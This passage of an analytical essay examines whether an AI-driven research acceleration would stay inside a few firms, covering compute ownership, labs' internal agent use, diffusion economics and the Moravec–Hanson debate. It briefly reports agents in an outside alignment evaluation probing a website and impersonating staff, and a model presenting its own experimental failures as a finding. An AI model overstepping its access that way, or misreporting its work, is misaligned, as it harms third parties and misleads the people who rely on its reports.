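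On those figures, serving no customers would have doubled OpenAI's research compute and raised Anthropic's by about two-thirds. But OpenAI's total compute was growing fourfold a year, so it could expect a doubling every six months anyway, with customers helping to pay for it. Giving up customers makes sense only if the explosion is likely to finish within months or if a few months' lead would be decisive. Commercial pressure therefore makes a wholly secret project unlikely for most of the process, but it does little to stop a company from using its best system on its own research first.

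### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Its data leave out some owners, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the five. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

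So few companies own so much computing partly because data centres are expensive to build. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping one that draws a gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $70 billion. OpenAI could use that much because it rented nearly all of it.

Epoch AI estimates a range for how much compute each of the five best-supplied developers could use at the end of 2025, and gives the true figure a 90% chance of falling within that range.

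| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the better supported. The company disclosed how much power its data centres used, and Epoch AI worked out how many chips that power would run, given the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gave 1.64 million. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips among AI laboratories, advertising and other uses.

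The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or that its chips may be cheaper to rent.

The five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The central estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million were in use worldwide, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use, so the five developers' share was 38%. If installation takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half. The rest runs open-weight models and those of smaller developers, along with systems for biology, robotics, image generation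 and social media recommendations.

These estimates count against any claim that one company controls AI computing. OpenAI had the largest central estimate, at only 10–15% of the world total, and Google DeepMind may have had more. If one of these companies began an intelligence explosion, several others would have enough chips to attempt one too, though how long they would take to catch up is a separate question.

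This is a weaker objection to the claim that concentrated compute is enough to start an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires enough chips under one organization's control, whatever their share of the world's supply. OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents, half of its fleet, for research and development. Those chips would have done the same work even if the rest of the world had owned ten times as many.

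Leading developers can also grow by renting compute they don't already use. Anthropic, for example, gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents by renting Colossus 1 from xAI. That was equal to a quarter of what Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025, and it was a large part of what xAI had been using.

A hypothetical example from Epoch AI shows how quickly large holders could run out of room to increase their share of the world's compute. In it, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. The industry was already on course to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026, close to 1% of the world's output, so Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

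The owners keep some power over developers that rent. OpenAI mostly rents on long-term contracts, so a cloud company would find it hard to withdraw the chips quickly but could decline to renew. OpenAI also cannot move every chip that runs its models to research, because Microsoft sells access to OpenAI models from its own data centres, and OpenAI may have no say over what else those machines do. Google has the strongest position, since it owns its chips, has its own frontier laboratory and rents capacity to Anthropic.

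### What the holders do with them

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

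By these numbers, Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute seems far too low for an AI researcher. At the price he used, $600 buys 20 million tokens, which he would count as a day's work for about 400 people. OpenAI counts about three days of agent work for each day of human work. The comparison is rough, because it sets a median against an average and because customers also pay for the text an agent reads. If agents need about a hundred times as many tokens as he assumed, his estimate of 100 million researchers falls to about one million.

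Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports in October 2026 that the dollar value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, the median researcher's use would grow from $600 to about $2.5 million a day in a year, so growth will have to slow within a year or so unless the agents become much cheaper to run.

Hours and dollars measure how much AI the researchers use, but an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. Anthropic has tried to measure who does the work, and said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

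OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

No outside body has verified either company's measure, and both have reason to want investors to think that research is speeding up. Even if the figures are accurate, they describe people directing AI systems, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument requires systems that can take over the whole job. OpenAI and Anthropic already have enough chips to run far more agents than they have researchers, but they have not yet shown that the agents can choose good problems and complete the work without help.

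However, the companies have shown that they can keep a capability from the public while continuing to sell AI. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Axios reported that the company would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Both companies were trying to prevent misuse, and neither restriction is evidence of a secret intelligence explosion. Withholding a system from customers also does not keep its effects inside the company. In 2026, systems that had not yet gone on sale affected several organisations outside the AI companies.

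## The case that the effects wait on wide use

A new AI system can transform its owner's research without changing most of the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a new AI method, such as large language models. Innovation turns the method into products, such as a code editor that uses a language model. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society. It starts with early adopters, who might make a simple app for themselves, and continues as people adapt what they do to the technology.

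A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the steps with an example from law. A developer trains a new language model, somebody uses it to build a better legal research tool, and then law firms have to be persuaded to adopt the tool. According to the review, Narayanan and Kapoor consider most generative AI advances to date to be invention, with a little innovation, and think diffusion is still a long way off.

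An intelligence explosion would mainly speed up invention. Suppose a new kind of system takes two years to invent, two more to turn into dependable products and ten to spread through an industry. If automated researchers cut the first step to a month, the industry gets the full benefit after about twelve years instead of fourteen. The saving is small whenever adoption takes most of the time. Automated researchers could also speed up product design, but a hospital would still have to change its procedures and train its staff.

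Individuals have taken up AI quickly (OpenAI has roughly one billion users), so any long delay must come from adaptation. That delay limits how soon AI changes output, wages and the organisation of firms, but it does not stop one company from using AI to improve AI.

### Research is a small part of the economy

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, tries to measure how much wide use matters. American workers' output per hour grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Roughly half of that growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Research by private firms contributed only 0.2 percentage points, according to official estimates. Erdil and Barnett add about as much again for public research, so all research accounts for about a fifth of the growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread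 of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

They then compare how much the economy gains from more labour and from more research. Raising labour by 1% raises output by about 0.6%, which they think is around five times the effect of 1% more research. On those figures, machines that doubled the effective workforce would raise output by about half, while doubling research would raise it by about 9%. A company selling AI has a further reason to sell it for ordinary work rather than research, because firms that do research capture only part of the benefit and so will pay less for the AI.

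These comparisons use data from an economy where research grows slowly. An intelligence explosion might multiply research effort thousands of times, and nobody knows whether the same ratios would hold. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. That is at least as much as all the growth in output per hour they started from. But they claim the same technology would be worth more in ordinary jobs.

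They also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can take over research. To show why, they went through 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six. The other eight included the most important task on the list, following safety procedures with toxic materials. Most of the remaining seven involved laboratory work, equipment or long studies that somebody has to plan and direct.

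This argument fits AI research poorly, because researchers do nearly all of it on computers. Erdil and Barnett respond that the research also needs experiments, and therefore more chips once the existing ones become a bottleneck. AI could help make those chips only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply that chain. If Erdil and Barnett are right, wide use affects whether an intelligence explosion can continue, as well as its effect on the economy.

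Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today. But they expect that several waves of job losses would come first, and that public opinion about AI would change well before science or economic growth sped up sharply.

### How much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), dismissed much of Kurzweil's book but took its forecast of ever cheaper computing seriously. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in twenty. Computers might then do mostly the same jobs as before at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Or they might take over more kinds of work, as they had with photography and music, so that a growing part of the economy improved at the computer industry's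 pace.

He expressed the difference as the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If halving the price doubles the quantity people buy, they spend the same amount, and the elasticity is one. If the quantity more than doubles, spending rises and the elasticity is above one, and if it less than doubles, spending falls.

The table shows this for an economy that spends $5 of every $100 on computing. The price of computing halves ten times, which takes twenty years at Quiggin's pace, and spending on everything else stays at $95.

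| Elasticity | Quantity bought after one halving | Spending after ten halvings | Computing's share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | $0.16 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | $5 | 5% |
| 1.1 | 2.14 times as much | $10 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | $160 | 63% |

Multiplying computing's share by its yearly improvement gives a rough estimate of what it adds to growth. Doubling every two years is an improvement of 41% a year. At that rate, a 5% share adds about two percentage points to the economy's growth. A 0.2% share adds less than a tenth of a point, however capable the computers are. A 63% share adds about 26 points, far more than modern economies normally grow in a year.

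Quiggin called this a knife-edge because growth continues at its familiar rate of around 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one. He thought it was slightly above one in 2005, since computing's share of investment had risen but computers still drove only a small part of the economy. He also suggested that it might stay near one because many problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where each further step in accuracy takes several times as much computing as the last.

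AI spending in 2026 suggests that demand has an elasticity above one. Epoch AI estimates that AI's price is falling 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology, yet Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year. These figures don't isolate the effect of price, because better models would have raised demand at any price and investors are paying for capacity before all the customers have arrived. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and spending will keep rising only if buyers keep finding work for those agents.

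In Quiggin's argument, the price of machine work matters a great deal, but only because of how buyers respond to it. The argument doesn't address who owns the machines. It is also about growth, and computing can be a tiny share of spending and still be important to the people who use it. For example, an intelligence service's computers could alter the balance of power between two countries without visibly changing national spending.

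### Adoption in 2026

The share of American firms that reported using AI in a Census Bureau survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. The survey counts firms that use AI, so a firm where a few people consult a chatbot may count the same as one that has reorganised all its work around AI.

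*The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Companies may find it hard to tell how much of their profit comes from AI, and spending on new tools can hide early gains. Earlier computers also spread for years before productivity statistics showed much benefit.

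Software development is a more revealing case, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately.

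The developers adopted up to three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
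| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it with the rest of the program and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. In a simple model with this elasticity and equal weight on the two inputs, doubling the code alone raises finished output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

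The researchers also tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

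The missing app users don't matter much to an AI company, because it can write software for its own researchers and use it the same day. Demirer and colleagues did not measure software that firms keep for internal use. The human review bottleneck could matter more. If people at the company must check every change an agent makes to a training program, writing code 17 times as fast will not make research 17 times as fast.

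Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's work without such checks. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning that a task could safely be left to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

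One of Astra's mistakes shows why an employer would reject work at that level. While running a trial experiment on other models, Astra gave them too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An expert would have had to read the work closely to catch the error, which uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the newer models Epoch AI tested in November also fell short.

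Scores like these could rise for some time before people work differently, and the change could then come quickly. Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. The test covers only a few tasks from one small research organisation, so it is weak evidence of when other employers will reach the same point.

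AI performance on freelance work has improved faster. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 paid projects that people had completed through the website Upwork, taking 29 hours each on average. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the person's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best model succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% in mid-2026, and Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

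That increase makes it risky to assume that AI will remain inadequate for most office work. But the projects leave out much of what makes a job hard to hand over, such as talking to the client or working on an assignment for months. AI's performance on work inside the AI companies also seems to lag behind its test scores. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on the length of research task its systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If his comparison is sound, the messiness of real work slows AI research too.

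### Uses that need few users

A government can benefit from reading a rival's messages without selling that capability to anyone, and it would lose its advantage if the rival found out. Cyber operations and weapons research also need only a few users, often in governments that will pay for the technology long before a commercial market exists. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms therefore doesn't limit how soon AI could change who is able to coerce others or do serious harm.

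In computer security, a few users of AI can have very wide effects, because a flaw in a common program affects everyone who runs it, including people who have never used AI. In July 2026 Epoch AI described a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, and took it as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them.

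AI agents can also cause trouble before anyone has chosen to use them for that purpose. In October 2026, during an alignment evaluation by an outside company, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not get any private data.

Slow adoption may even help an attacker, because one group with a capable system can start looking for weaknesses at once, while defence depends on thousands of organisations installing fixes. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, therefore warns against slowing defence while adversaries improve their attacks. It also argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

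Political power is a less clear case. A small group could use AI to plan a seizure of power or to produce propaganda for millions of people. But governing a country takes officials, police and soldiers, some of whom may refuse orders. Machines could make a ruler less dependent on these people only by doing much of their work, which would be wide use inside the state even if no private firm adopted them.

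A project with few users still needs data, skilled people and physical tests. Codebreakers need intercepted messages, and a sound cipher may defeat even a very capable machine. A weapons laboratory has to make materials, measure how they behave and build something that works outside a simulation. Erdil and Barnett's list of medical scientists' tasks illustrates how much practical work is involved in a field that outsiders might think is mostly reasoning. A government can pay for all this without waiting for a market, but it still has to run the tests and wait for the results.

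Forethought accepts part of this. It expects that after an intelligence explosion in software, AI companies would at first lack data on how to do most real-world jobs. But it thinks the automated researchers would by then have invented a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, so companies could gather enough data in a few months. The method could work well outside the data centre even if the models trained there did not. For example, the learning method behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go.

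This reply depends on the explosion producing such a method, which is uncertain. It also addresses only how many examples a machine needs, not how long each one takes to produce. A system that can learn to improve a missile from ten test flights still has to wait for those flights, and then for a factory to build the missiles. An attack on software involves much less waiting, because the attacker can often practise on a copy of the target's programs inside the same data centre.

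## Whether AI advances through large machines or many researchers

An intelligence explosion begins with faster AI research. Two obvious ways to fund this are to buy very large machines for a few researchers or ordinary machines for many. Moravec thought the power of researchers' machines set the pace of AI. In 1998 Hanson asked him why, if so, anyone should pay for more than a handful of researchers.

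### Thirty years at one MIPS

General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but by Moravec's account AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS, a million instructions a second. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers available, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Their later machines cost less and less but were hardly any faster. The PDP-10s they used for almost all of the 1970s fell just short of 1 MIPS, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer reached that speed.

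AI researchers had used thirty years of falling prices almost entirely to get more computers rather than faster ones. One benefit was that a researcher with a workstation no longer had to wait for a turn on a shared machine. Moravec blames the stall in computing power per program mainly on lack of money, and partly on a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990 there was no cheaper computer to move to, and the power available to a single AI program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In the same years, programs became able to recognise speech and robots drove across country.

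From 1960 onwards, computer companies lent their best equipment to chess programmers because they liked the publicity. The programs' ratings rose from 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Deep Blue had 3 million MIPS for chess, 6,000 times what an ordinary AI program had a year later. Moravec attributes the improvement partly to a handful of good ideas, but mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. Oil exploration and intelligence gathering also kept access to the largest computers, because the returns justified the cost.

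Faster machines help unusually much in chess, because a program can list every legal move and usually plays better when it looks further ahead. Hanson suspected that Moravec's other examples, such as reading handwriting and recognising speech, were also problems where faster machines help unusually much. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought the work needed too much computing. They had instead chosen problems where they believed progress was limited by how much a program knew, and a faster machine might not help with those problems at all.

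Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake". He thought that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that reproducing it would take enormous computing power as well as enormous knowledge. Later events support him. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises "The Bitter Lesson", an influential essay by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge into AI systems by hand, while breakthroughs came more often from simple methods that could use more computing. Language models now learn from text much of what those researchers had hoped to write down.

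### Ten researchers or a thousand

Hanson mainly asked whether the pace of AI progress depended on the median researcher's machine or on the largest one any AI researcher could use. If it depended on the median machine, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few people and "firing all the rest". If it depended on the largest, Moravec had to show that AI researchers had no powerful machines before 1990. Hanson thought some had used Connection Machines, which combined thousands of small processors.

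During a sabbatical at the Connection Machine's manufacturer in 1992, Moravec adapted a robot program to a model with 4,096 processors in half a dozen ways. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, because the processors lost so much time exchanging data. His desktop workstation managed 20 MIPS. He added that all the money AI had received over the decades wouldn't have bought and maintained a serious supercomputer.

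Moravec calculated that moving the computers from 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have given those sites 100 times the computing power, a lead of about seven years. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers would still give each ten times as much, so by Moravec's reasoning AI would have advanced faster at a tenth of the cost.

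Moravec conceded that other limits would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. He expected commercial competition to find the best balance between faster machines and more researchers, or "faster typewriters and more monkeys". Four days later he sent Hanson a simple model of this tradeoff.

In the model, a researcher and a fully supported workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and AI with full human performance needs a million times as much, or 100 million MIPS. The price of computing halves every year, so a workstation at the same price reaches that level in about 20 years. Giving each researcher twice as much computing brings the date forward by one year.

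The table shows Moravec's four scenarios. He gives the yearly cost only for the first, and the other costs are calculated from his assumptions. By these figures, his later scenarios leave much of the original $200 million unspent. The last two columns, also calculated, show what happens if the survivors spend all of it.

| Researchers | Workstations' worth of computing each | AI arrives | Yearly cost | Computing each on $200 million | AI arrives on $200 million |
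|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Year 20 | $200 million | 1 | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 | Year 19 | $150 million | 3 | Year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 | Year 17 | $112.5 million | 15 | Year 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 | Year 14 | $101 million | 199 | Year 12.4 |

In the last scenario, each of the ten researchers has a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year. If they succeed, human-level AI will cost 100 times the ordinary budget of $100,000. With prices halving every year, it would take about 6.6 years to come within that budget. Moravec remarked that few uses would be worth $10 million a year, so most people would have to wait. Reaching his $1,000 threshold would take more than thirteen years. If the researchers spent the full $200 million, the machines would start at 199 times the ordinary budget and take 7.6 years to come within it.

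If the model were complete, an intelligence explosion would be hard to start during that interval. Each supercomputer could run one AI that does the work of one person, so the ten machines would add only ten researchers, each at 100 times a human salary. But the model assumes that training an AI takes the same computing power as running it. Moravec's own paper suggests that training takes a thousand times as much. In that case, the machine that trained the first human-level AI could then run 1,000 copies of it, years before anyone with an ordinary budget could run even one. Today's developers are much closer to this second case.

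Moravec doubted that ten people could get that far. He saw AI research as repeating evolution's trial and error about ten million times faster, but only because hundreds of thousands of people in information technology were contributing. Many of their contributions depended on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". In his scenarios, the thousand researchers would have put in a combined 20,000 years of work by year 20, while the ten would have put in 140 by year 14. To match the larger group, each year of the ten's work would have to achieve as much as 143 years of the thousand's.

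Hanson replied that a complete model would have to include how many attempts human-level AI needed, what each one cost and how the number of attempts grew with the number of researchers. He thought a production function would be even better. This is a formula giving the rate of successful attempts for any combination of researchers and computer speed, and funders could use it to calculate the best plan. He also pointed out that leaving this function out had an odd consequence. If adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Economists have since tried to estimate such functions for AI research, with disputed results.

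Another commenter on the paper, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't simply buy the large machine. If $20 million would bring a computer close to human intelligence, he suggested, $30 million or $40 million might take it further, and the process could then "bootstrap" itself to very cheap and very powerful minds. This is close to Good's argument for an expensive first machine. Moravec thought the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that nobody with that much money believed in it. He compared AI researchers to atomic physicists before the Second World War, who had little support until the atomic bomb. He also thought the money would speed up progress by only a few years, because computers were improving exponentially with time, while extra spending bought "merely linear increases". He expected a commercial market in robots to bring in far more investment later.

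### Two gaming cards and a thousand machines

Fourteen years later, in 2012, a small team at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to produce one of the most influential results in AI. Its neural network, AlexNet, beat better-equipped competitors to win the ImageNet contest in recognising what photographs show. The team trained it on 1.2 million labelled images in five or six days. The cards contained graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to draw video games that also do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. But the cards' memory and the time the team was willing to wait limited the size of the network, and the team expected faster GPUs to improve its results.

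Google had meanwhile tried a far larger machine. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with a billion connections, trained for three days on 1,000 computers with 16,000 processor cores. It learned to detect human faces and cats from ten million unlabelled images. When the researchers used it as the starting point for sorting pictures into 22,000 categories, it was right 15.8% of the time, a 70% improvement on the previous best.

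Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, judged that most researchers could not get as much equipment as Google had used for its deep learning experiments. They reproduced some of those experiments on three machines with four gaming graphics cards each. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the three machines at about $20,000. With 16 machines, the researchers trained a network of more than 11 billion parameters in a few days.

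The fiftyfold drop in about 18 months came from a different type of chip and a great deal of skilled engineering. Cheaper chips alone would have produced a far smaller drop. Coates and colleagues explain that a card could process a training image in milliseconds, but sending the resulting updates over ordinary network cables would have taken at least eight seconds. They installed much faster links and wrote their own software, though an early version used less than a third of each card's speed. Moravec had met the same difficulty on the Connection Machine.

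The reproduction doesn't show that the large machine was unnecessary. The computer scientist Andrew Ng worked on both projects, and the second team already knew the experiment was worth copying. AlexNet is better evidence for small machines, because its creators were the first to get their result, and later work on images drew much more on their method than on Google's.

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also came from modest hardware. Its inventors trained all the models in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight GPUs, according to Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He estimates that the training took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in total, which one H100 could now perform in about a day and a half. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the transformer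 improved models about as much as a sevenfold increase in compute, or nearly two years of the field's usual progress in methods.

This is strong evidence against the idea that important advances require a giant machine. But the researchers worked at Google, where they had colleagues and equipment that few universities could match, and Barnett's figure omits any failed experiments that the paper didn't report.

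### When the machines outgrew the universities

University laboratories produced about 65% of the largest AI models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). It covers 650 notable models and defines large models as the quarter that used the most compute for their time. By 2022, companies working without universities produced 81% of these large models. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) found that companies' share of research papers on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) rose faster after 2012, mainly because of large technology firms.

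The gap opened because companies increased their spending on compute exponentially, which Moravec had told Villa nobody would do. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the compute used to train AI models doubled about every six months from the early 2010s, or fourfold a year, while the traditional pace of progress in chips is a doubling every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year. Bigger budgets made up much of the difference.

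The largest model of its kind from a university-led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest company model, even though the team had a national supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Besiroglu and colleagues add that, besides having less money, universities rarely employ the specialist engineers needed to run thousands of chips together. Some academics also prefer questions that need little computing.

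By 2024, companies were producing nearly 90% of notable models and Epoch AI could identify none from universities, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The US National Science Foundation's September 2026 award for a centre to run a national AI computing resource for researchers was $35 million, less than OpenAI spent on rented computing on an average day in 2025.

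Most published research on foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks, still uses only a few GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024. Academics led 4,851 of them and company researchers 1,425, and the median accepted paper used four GPUs. But only 13% of the papers were about pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, and researchers most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models. Much academic work therefore starts from models that companies have already paid to train.

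Differences in computing power also explain little about which papers get cited. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers on language processing and compared the GPUs reported with the citations received. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the computing power but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for differences such as topic and year, ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher. Including hardware data improved predictions of that ranking very little.

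These results apply to a narrow range of machine sizes. In 2025, only 12% of the papers that gave a number of GPUs reported nine or more, so the comparison is mostly between one GPU and eight, and can't show what an organisation gains from 100,000. Papers also often understate the number they used. In a survey by Hao and colleagues, 46% of the respondents whose numbers could be compared had used more GPUs than their papers stated. Citations are an imperfect measure too, because companies may not publish their most valuable methods, and a widely cited paper may not improve the best models.

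Barnett instead lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much hardware the researchers used in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100s. A quarter of them required hardly any calculation because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, although some of these needed many chips for testing. Developing ZeRO, a technique for training a model across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

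The other half already needed more computing power than a small laboratory has, and the requirements are growing. Barnett finds that the computing power of the hardware used for a typical innovation grew 2.1-fold each year, while performance per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. The cost of suitable hardware therefore rose by about 65% a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. Renting them at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per chip would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million a month. A leading developer could supply hundreds of such projects with the chips it already has, but few university groups could pay for one.

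Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything companies kept secret, so the true amounts were higher. But researchers with less hardware might have found ways to test the same ideas with less computing.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead measured how much compute the main innovations saved and whether the savings depended on model size. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

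The researchers began with a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the older version needed to do equally well. Most changes had saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, predicted a total saving of 21.7 times. When they tested the changes together, the total was only 7.9 times, because the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still left the total below 100 times.

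The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, because the transformer's errors fell faster as compute increased. The figures in the table come from extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 budgets |
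|---|---|
| LSTM to an early form of transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 times |
| All of them together | About 3,360 times |

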